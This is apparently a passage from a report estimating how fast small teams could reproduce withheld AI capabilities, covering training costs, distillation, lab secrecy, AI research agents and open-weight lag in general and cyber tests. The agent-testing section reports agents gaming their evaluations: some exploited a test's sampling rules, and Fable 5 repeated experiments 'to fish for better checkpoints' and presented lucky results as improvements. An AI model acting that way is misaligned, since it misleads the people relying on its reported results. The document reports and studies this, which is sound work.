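The first two rows come from Pilz and colleagues. The price of the cheaper GPT-3 is a claim by Mosaic, the company that trained it. The last row compares the cost of OpenGPT-2 with Andrej Karpathy's recent figure. If the price of GPT-2 had fallen 8.5-fold a year since 2019, training it would now cost about five cents.

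At the rates in this table, the cost of a $100 million run would fall to $1 million in 3.5 to 4.5 years, instead of 2.2 years.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han tested the methods of the GPT-2 era more directly. They trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. For 2019 they used GPT-2's design and OpenWebText, the text that Gokaslan and Cohen had collected. By 2025, better text had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient in six years, slightly less than a doubling each year.

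This agrees well with the cost of training GPT-2, which fell by a factor of nearly 700 in 6.4 years. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two years, cheaper hardware explains a factor of about nine. The remaining factor of about 74 also works out to slightly less than a doubling each year.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) offers a likely explanation for Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate: some improvements save much more computing in large training runs than in small ones. An earlier study had estimated that methods for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from a small model and measured how much more computing it then needed. Together with other improvements from the literature, these accounted for a gain of less than 100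 times at small scale.

The largest improvement found in the experiments was replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computing as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the scale of 2017's notable models gives a gap of about 77 times. The models in the experiments had at most 29 million weights, a tiny fraction of the size of a modern model, so the figures for large scale depend heavily on that extrapolation.

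*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each word, might save about 10% of the computing in a run of 10²⁰ operations but make a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A student training a small model would hardly notice the improvement, but a team trying to match a model that originally took 10²⁵ operations would get the full fourfold gain, because the relevant saving is the one at the scale of the original run.

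The GPT-2 figures are therefore probably too pessimistic for a capability that a lab withholds today, since the lab will have used vastly more computing power than GPT-2 needed. But the saving should slow down, because each improvement shrinks the required run and the next improvement then applies to a smaller run. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain they could explain to two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. If progress comes in a few large jumps, an average yearly rate is a poor guide to the next two or three years.

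A reasonable range for the $100 million run is two to four and a half years. A team planning defences should take the two-year figure seriously, because it is based on the sixfold rate, which comes from the kind of model that labs now withhold.

### What the labs disclosed in late 2026

Labs usually keep secret how much computing they use to train their models, so outsiders have had to guess. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year had taken under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that had advanced the state of the art. Public estimates had usually been too high.

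NVIDIA's H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the rate DeepSeek used for its own figures, the run would cost roughly $140 million. Newer chips would lower the cost, as would less precise arithmetic, which the H100 does about twice as fast.

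"Most Claude models" may not include the ones that matter here. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out that the figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic's statement does not rule out Mythos and Fable having used more. Nesov considers the case in which Fable 5 needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which would cost about $420 million at the same prices. Methods that became available in 2026 might then cut the requirement to 10²⁶ operations. These are guesses by an informed outsider, but they show how quickly a lab's own cost of repeating its work might fall.

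An outsider would probably pay more, because Anthropic hasn't published its methods. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If its private methods made it three times as efficient as an outsider, the outsider's bill would be three times as high and would take longer to become affordable. The extra wait would be about six months if prices fall 8.5-fold a year, or about 13 months if they fall 2.8-fold. Keeping methods secret therefore delays outsiders less when public methods are improving quickly.

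Some people think progress in training has recently sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity is the logarithm of perplexity, the measure on which Connor Leahy's GPT-2 copy had scored poorly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

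Multiplying the sixfold rate by seven would be a mistake, because log-perplexity falls when a developer uses more computing as well as when its methods improve, and OpenAI's figures alone aren't enough to separate the two effects. The jump may also reflect one company catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to train larger base models successfully, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. This explanation fits the data well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although almost three years separated them. It also mentions concerns that the test sample was small and that OpenAI had changed how its models split text into tokens.

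Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that METR put the acceleration at between four and ten times, and that measures of what the models can do showed no comparable change. Even if better methods account for all of the acceleration, most of those methods are OpenAI's secrets, so they would lower OpenAI's costs right away and everyone else's only when they spread.

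Pretraining is also only part of what makes a model capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text, according to Radar Digital, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on the index, while o3 scored 149. Reinforcement learning produced much of the difference. It can be far cheaper than pretraining, as DeepSeek-R1 showed, so a team that already has a good base model may be able to reproduce a withheld capability for much less than the cost of a full training run.

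Specialised models can also be far cheaper to train than general ones. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepMind's original AlphaFold, which predicted protein structures, needed only about 10²⁰ operations, around a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. That would cost about $140 on today's rented chips. Computing power is hardly an obstacle to outsiders for a capability like this, and how soon they can reproduce it depends on whether they have the data and the skill.

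### What the price of a training run leaves out

The price given for training a model normally covers only the final, successful run. It leaves out earlier tests on smaller models and large runs that failed. Going by Ben Cottier's estimate for the whole project, the computing for Meta's copy of GPT-3 cost about 3.5 times as much as the final run. The gap seems to have been larger for GPT-3 itself. Pilz and colleagues give a training cost of at least $4.6 million, while Cottier estimates that all the computing cost about $49 million. The two figures rest on different assumptions about prices, so the true ratio could be well below ten.

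Meta could spend less on experiments because OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked, but someone copying a withheld model today usually knows less about how the lab did it. If experiments multiply the bill by 3.5, they add about seven months to the wait if prices fall 8.5-fold a year, or about 15 months if prices fall 2.8-fold a year.

Salaries don't fall the way the price of computing does. If 20 engineers cost $300,000 each per year, including taxes and benefits, a year of their work costs $6 million. That is a minor expense beside a $100 million training run, but six times the cost of a $1 million one. Estimates that consider only computing therefore become less accurate as its price falls. Volunteers may work for free, but EleutherAI found that they often leave before the work is done.

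The team then has to run the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Stored at one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. Just holding the model would take 35 of these chips, which would cost $70 an hour, or about $610,000 a year if the team kept it running. Running it would take some additional memory. The team can reduce the cost by storing the weights less precisely, at some risk to quality, or by renting the chips only when it needs them.

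Paying for each task is often cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 figure from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre of about £65 for one full attempt by a public model at a simulated attack on a company network. No public model completed the exercise.

For a team that wants to offer a service or search thousands of programs for flaws, running the model can easily cost more than training it. Such a team may be able to afford to train the model but not to use it much.

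### What small and new labs have trained

A few million dollars now buys a useful general model, though one well behind the leaders. In November 2025, Ai2, a non-profit research institute, released Olmo 3, a family of models with up to 32 billion weights that it had trained from scratch. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing for the largest version cost a little under $3 million. Ai2 found that this version came close to Qwen3-32B, a model of the same size that Alibaba had released that April. Ai2 published its data and code as well as the weights, so other teams can start from a training process that works.

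Arcee, an American start-up with about 30 employees, went much further. In January 2026 it released Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion weights that it had trained from scratch. Arcee put the cost at about $20 million, including salaries and the smaller models it had trained on the way. It compared Trinity Large with Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that Meta had released nine months earlier and that was no longer near the state of the art. Few groups of 30 people can raise $20 million. Since a company this small managed the engineering, its case supports the idea that the need for computing power, and for the money to pay for it, keeps most small teams out.

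Prime Intellect, another American start-up, built INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, from a base model with 106 billion weights that Z.ai had already published, so it did not need to do any pretraining. It fine-tuned the model and then used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The result shows what a small company can do in post-training, but not whether it could have built the base model itself.

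Thinking Machines, founded by former OpenAI employees, shows how far behind even a prominent new lab can be. In October 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch compared models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Thinking Machines' best models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, scored 25 and 26. The five leading models scored between 54 and 58, and Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46. A small team looking for a model to build on would do much better with Xiaomi's than with either Inkling model, although a model that scores half as high isn't necessarily half as capable.

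Two other well-funded new labs had not released a model by October 2026, according to FutureSearch. Ineffable Intelligence, which the former DeepMind researcher David Silver founded in late 2025, raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, and AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion. Both are young and may have aims other than building a general chatbot, so this is weak evidence about what their money could buy. Reflection AI has released an open-weight model and has enough money and computing power to train larger ones, but FutureSearch judges its first model to be far behind the leaders.

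FutureSearch's median forecast is that Reflection will reach the frontier in October 2031. Reaching the frontier is much harder than reproducing a capability from 2026, because the leading labs will keep improving. Reflection could therefore match today's withheld models years earlier.

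## Estimating the data, know-how and labour

A team that can pay for computing power also needs data to train on, methods that work and people to run the project. Ordinary text and labour are getting cheaper for outsiders. Specialised data can still cost millions of dollars, though a team can avoid much of that expense by training on another model's outputs. Unpublished methods reach outsiders eventually, but the timing is hard to predict.

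### Training data

Text from the web is now almost free. EleutherAI's volunteers had to assemble their own collection, but a team starting today can download FineWeb, a cleaned collection that Hugging Face published in 2024. It contains about 15 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as GPT-3 trained on. Patel and Han found that better text had made training 12 times as efficient, and they used public collections, so that gain is available to anyone.

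Models also train on more text than they used to. *Open-weight models*, a set of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that training data per active weight (a weight the model uses for each token) grew 3.1-fold a year between 2022 and mid-2025. A small team can get this text for free but has to pay for the computing to process it.

Only large companies buy much licensed text. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts, and the Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's deal with News Corp at more than $250 million over five years. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. These sums don't measure how much the text improves a model, because part of the money buys protection from lawsuits, which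 matters less to a small team that is unlikely to be sued.

Post-training needs scarcer material, such as solutions written by experts and practice environments for reinforcement learning. An environment consists of a task, the tools for attempting it and a program that marks the result. In a typical one, the model has to repair broken software so that it passes a set of tests. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

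For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) built eight AI research problems for testing models, which they estimate took an average of 30 hours each to design and implement. At $100 an hour, each task would cost about $3,000, and 1,000 tasks would cost about $3 million. Many training tasks are simpler than these, but a lab may need far more than 1,000.

Builders also have to close loopholes. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes an environment in which AI models try to speed up the training of a small language model. In earlier versions, some models exploited the rules on sample numbers to pass the statistical test, so the company fixed the number of runs and locked the scoring program. It has published the whole set-up, which other teams can use for free. Teams that want a capability with no public environment still have to build one.

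### Training on another model's outputs

Distillation replaces much of this specialised data. In its original form, a small "student" model learns from all the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to possible next words. If the teacher gives word *w* the probability *q*(*w*) and the student gives it *p*(*w*), training reduces

loss = −Σ *q*(*w*) ln *p*(*w*),

where the sum runs over every word in the vocabulary. A teacher that gives "river" 60% and "stream" 30% thereby shows the student that both words fit. Customers of a frontier model usually get only the finished text. For them *q* is 1 for the word the teacher wrote and 0 for all others, so each word carries less information, but most people still call this distillation.

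Distillation is cheaper than original training because the teacher's developer has already paid for the trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a model may fail at a hard problem many times before it succeeds, and the developer pays for every attempt. The student trains directly on the successful solutions.

The amounts of text are small too. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), calculates that DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil its reasoning model R1 into smaller models. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, buying that much output would cost $60,000, which most small companies could afford.

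How much computing this saves is uncertain. Ho thinks a developer might need several times less for a broadly capable model, and might save far more if only a narrow ability matters. He admits the evidence is thin. Ai2's Olmo 3 needed about a sixth as many tokens as comparable open models, but distillation was only one part of its training. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although GPT-5-mini does quite a bit worse on some benchmarks.

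Distillation transfers factual knowledge poorly, especially to a small student model. The smallest model DeepSeek distilled from R1, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 83.9% on the MATH-500 competition problems, against R1's 97.3%. But on the science questions of GPQA Diamond it scored 33.8%, against R1's 71.5%, and guessing among the four options would give 25%. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. He also warns that distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than on other work.

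Copying text is also a poor way to learn tasks that involve acting and reacting, such as operating software for hours. Ho cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that a model usually has to learn such tasks through its own trial and error, so the developer still needs environments for it to practise in.

A lab can prevent direct distillation by keeping a model entirely to itself, but selling a restricted version gives up some of that protection. For example, the ordinary answers of Claude Fable 5 reflect some of the general ability of Claude Mythos 5.

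### The accusations against Chinese developers

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, but gave no figures. DeepSeek denies copying reasoning from OpenAI's models.

The accusations became more specific in 2026. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had prompted Claude more than 16 million times, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in June the company accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses. Google's complaint involved one actor that allegedly prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times, according to Fast Company Middle East.

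In July, White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had targeted Fable 5 through large-scale distillation (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In September, the National Security Agency and other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. By late October, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven labs in China (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*). OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation at the end of September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

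Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times when Chen and Zhang published their article in June. They quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". In September, China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless. It described distillation as a common practice that US companies also use, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry's answer leaves open what the companies did, because calling a practice common doesn't deny it.

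Outsiders can't check the counts, and even accurate counts would be a poor measure of the effect on the models. The s1 team greatly improved a reasoning score with only 1,000 examples, while a million prompts could achieve little if they covered tasks the student model could already do. EconoTimes notes that neither the government's advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much Chinese AI as a whole depends on distillation.

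### How much of the catch-up copying explains

Anthropic told American officials that distillation helps China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview sooner. Other researchers doubt that distillation matters so much. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that these researchers saw no evidence for the US claim of IP theft against Moonshot, and that some pointed to technical innovations in its model Kimi K3.

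The dates also limit what Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5. Anthropic put that model on sale in June, and Kratsios made his accusation on 22 July. Moonshot would hardly have had time between those dates to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion weights. If it did copy Fable 5, the copying most likely affected post-training. It could have used earlier Claude models over a longer period.

Ho takes a position between the two. He notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. He guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks such a gap several-fold but doesn't close it. For example, if distillation made a developer's computing power go four times as far, a company with a tenth of Anthropic's computing power would still be behind by a factor of 2.5.

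MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more computing for experiments than for their final training runs, according to Ho. They would have little reason to do that if they could get everything they needed from Claude's answers. This is the best evidence that distillation is only part of the explanation, though it concerns two companies and doesn't show how well the others could do without copying.

Some researchers look for signs of copying in the words and phrases a model overuses. DeepSeek seems, by this method, to have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. But Ho has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models trained on DeepSeek's data, and he isn't sure how much weight to give any of this. The web now contains so much AI-written text that a model could pick up another's phrasing without its developer intending it.

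A small team has little reason to care whether an open-weight model is strong because its developer copied Claude or because of the developer's own ideas, but the difference greatly affects forecasts. If copying proved essential and labs kept their best models from the public for longer, open-weight developers would fall further behind.

### Methods that labs no longer publish

OpenAI had largely stopped describing how it built its models by the time of GPT-4, and other labs have also become more cautious about publishing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying publication of strategically important papers about generative AI by six months.

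Developers of open-weight models now publish many of the methods that the leading labs keep secret. One of DeepSeek's is GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind R1. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt *i* gets a reward *rᵢ*, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then uses

advantage of attempt *i* = (*rᵢ* − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

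If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, the correct attempts get about +1.7 and the wrong ones get about −0.6. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. An older approach needed a second neural network to judge how well an attempt was going, which took extra memory and computing. Any team can now use the simpler method without inventing it.

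Ai2 publishes its training data along with its methods, but this is rare. Full accounts of what failed are also rare, though they save others from repeating failed experiments. Ho notes that AI labs use most of the computing they buy for experiments, so an outsider who has to rediscover a secret method is short of computing power as well as ideas.

Outsiders can sometimes work out a method from very little information. The academics who built RoseTTAFold knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design, but they reached 80.3% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. Ho has heard, by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after o1 was announced, though Anthropic had the chips and specialists to begin at once. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a general cycle in which a frontier lab makes an advance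 and rivals eventually identify what changed and rebuild it.

People who change jobs take methods with them. Researchers leave OpenAI for smaller developers such as France's Mistral AI, but some move in the opposite direction, and the leading labs pay more. A junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, according to Ho, while DeepSeek pays the equivalent of $100,000 to $200,000. Even after adjusting for living costs, the American salaries are about twice as high. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

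Experienced people don't guarantee a good model either. Despite its former OpenAI employees, Thinking Machines was still far behind the leaders in October 2026. By then, what its founders had learned at OpenAI was more than a year and a half old. A departing researcher can bring a small team up to date once, but the lab keeps learning afterwards. This matters less if the team only wants to match an ability the lab had when the researcher left.

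### AI agents as researchers

Salaries don't fall with the price of computing, but AI agents (models that use tools and work through long tasks by themselves) might do much of a team's work for less. Recent tests have given conflicting results on how close agents are to doing this.

Prime Intellect ran 153 trials with 18 models. Each agent had a computer with eight powerful chips for up to about eight days, and no internet access. It had to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps, and the best human entry took 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 81.7% of the gap between them. That took nearly nine days of agent time, or about 1,700 chip-hours, which would cost around $3,300 at $2 per chip-hour, plus the cost of running Fable 5.

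The open-weight Kimi K3 closed 52.2% of the gap, more than GPT-5.6 Sol (35.9%). With different scaffolding, Kimi K3 closed only 45.8%. A small team that runs Kimi K3 therefore has a fairly good research assistant that no lab can withdraw. None of the 18 models found a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect thinks methods from this contest may not work for large models.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested a narrower skill: choosing experiments and interpreting the results. The model under test described each experiment, and a separate AI model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. They recruited 24 human experts to work under the same rules without AI help, and compared models with the best expert on each task. Their main measure is

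compute multiplier = expert's chip-hours ÷ model's chip-hours

needed to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 on average, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts.

The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so they have become much faster at reaching a good result. Their final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no recent acceleration. The longest runs used only 40 hours on a single chip, so a human expert's advantage in a project lasting months might not show up in these results.

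Epoch AI set a harder problem, giving Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 chip-hours each to invent a better post-training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their methods with SDPO, a recent human invention that neither agent had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% ignoring the fact that it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

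Both agents repeated nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then presented the result as an improvement. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it ran these experiments "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A small team using such an agent would need someone able to notice the problem.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on research questions with no single score to improve. The questions came from two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when data in tables has changed. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for its running costs and further credits for chips. It did all the engineering without help. The original authors, acting as conference reviewers, scored its papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

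The agents had suggested sensible directions but dropped their most ambitious ones within ten hours, often after testing them on tiny or artificial datasets. They left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When other AI systems criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, but such low scores would be hard to explain by bias alone.

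### Why the tests disagree

Newer models explain only part of the difference. Fable 5 closed most of the gap in Prime Intellect's contest but achieved nothing in Epoch AI's test, so differences between the tasks must also matter a great deal.

In Prime Intellect's contest, an agent can measure every idea with one number, and the useful ideas were all similar to ones already in the literature. The agent gains most by testing many ideas carefully. Epoch AI also used a numerical score, but its agents had to devise a method that worked as well as one they didn't know. For the two papers, an agent also had to decide what would count as an answer. *TasteVal* is closer to Prime Intellect's contest, since Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results. Prime Intellect's locked marking program also made it hard to win by luck, which Epoch AI's agents tried to do.

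Someone reproducing a withheld capability often has published scores to aim for, so agents that are good at raising a score could help a lot. They would help less with making the copy work on unfamiliar tasks. Agents may also fail when they have clear instructions. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5 failed to match the SDPO paper's result even after Epoch AI gave it the paper's text.

The labs benefit from agents as well. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR investigation which found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because of AI's help with research. This speed-up could keep small teams from catching up with Anthropic, but it doesn't make a capability from 2026 any harder to copy, and copying it becomes easier if the labs release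 better agents.

The authors of the two-paper study warn in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the slowest part of a project limits the benefit of speeding up the rest. If a fraction *s* of the work goes *k* times as fast, the whole project goes

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times as fast.

If agents do 80% of the work a hundred times as fast as people, the whole project goes only 4.8 times as fast. A year's work for 20 engineers then becomes a year's work for about four, with salaries of roughly $1.25 million instead of $6 million, plus the cost of running the agents. Judging by these tests, the remaining engineers would have to choose the project's direction and catch false results, so they would need to be among the most experienced of the original 20.

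## Measuring how far open models trail closed ones

A small team can avoid most of the cost of training if another developer publishes a good enough model. To estimate how long the team would have to wait for one, researchers measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Recent estimates range from two to ten months, mostly because the researchers used different tests.

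### Turning a score into months

The basic method takes an open-weight model's score *s*, finds the first closed model that scored at least as well, and compares the dates:

lag = (date the open weights came out) − (date a closed model first scored *s* or more).

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown by the 29 days since its release, to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

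Closed models improve in steps, with each new release, so a small difference in score can change the measured lag by months. In April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index, which combines many benchmarks. That put it between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its lag was eight months if measured from GPT-5's release and five months if measured from Gemini 3 Pro's. The margin of error on its score ran from 148 to 159, so its true place may not be between those two models.

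### The British study of hacking ability

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested the two open-weight models the institute thought most likely to lead in cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

The institute first gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, at all four levels of difficulty. The lag was therefore 131 days, or just over four months.

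The models also had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. That put it level with Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, so the lag on this test was nearly seven months.

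AISI combined these results into a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This range applies only to the best open-weight model. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. It did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking even when new.

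The open-weight models were cheap to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At those prices, a small team could repeat all ten GLM-5.2 runs for about $460. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per short task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, counting only tasks that both always solved. AISI rented the open-weight models from other providers, so its own costs may have differed.

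AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has only a few networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't carry out a long plan. The networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeded there might not succeed against a well-protected company. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

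### Why estimates disagree

The choice of tests can change the measured gap a lot, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as closed models released two months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put it about eight months behind, level with GPT-5.

In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched or slightly beat Opus 4.6 on most of the public science and mathematics benchmarks. It did much worse than Opus 4.6 on two tests whose questions aren't public. It scored 44% against 60% on PortBench, in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, and 46% against 63% on a set of abstract puzzles. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, so it can't have picked those that made DeepSeek look bad. It also ran the model on chips it rented and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores,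 which makes a faulty set-up unlikely.

Developers trying to catch up have a strong reason to tune their models to public tests, but that may not explain the whole difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro also trailed Opus 4.6 by an estimated 32% to 46% on a public set of hacking challenges. Private tests tend to involve long tasks or unfamiliar puzzles, and open-weight models may be weaker at those.

A broader comparison from 2026 supports CAISI's finding. It used about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks to measure how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores, usually in steps of five percentage points. The lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because people who run private tests often use outside companies to host Chinese models so that their questions stay secret, and a badly configured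 host can lower a model's score.

CAISI converts all its results into a single rating, on which a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rating was 800 and that of GPT-5.5, the best closed model in the comparison, was 1,260. The odds therefore differ by a factor of

10^(460/400) ≈ 14.

If DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

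CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model level with GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months, and level with Claude Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity, a lag of four months. The cybersecurity result agrees with AISI's result on short tasks. In programming, GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, well below Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had described it as falling between Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The mathematics tests did not help measure the lag. On one of them, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and the other four models CAISI listed all scored at least 97%.

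Lags are shorter on Epoch AI's general index. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that the lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Its estimate for January to May 2026 was four months. The increase is well within the margin of error, and Epoch calculated the two averages differently.

Epoch AI's figures are low partly because of how it treats uncertainty. It resamples the benchmark results many times and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the samples. The less certain a model's score is, the easier this test is to pass. If Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the estimate for 2026 would rise from four months to six.

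For cybersecurity alone, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available since 2023 | General ability | 3.5 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability, partly private tests | 8 |
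| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available in 2026 | General ability | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability; cybersecurity | 6; 4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 2 at release, 3 a month later |

For work unlike the public benchmarks, six to eight months is a more realistic figure than two to four.

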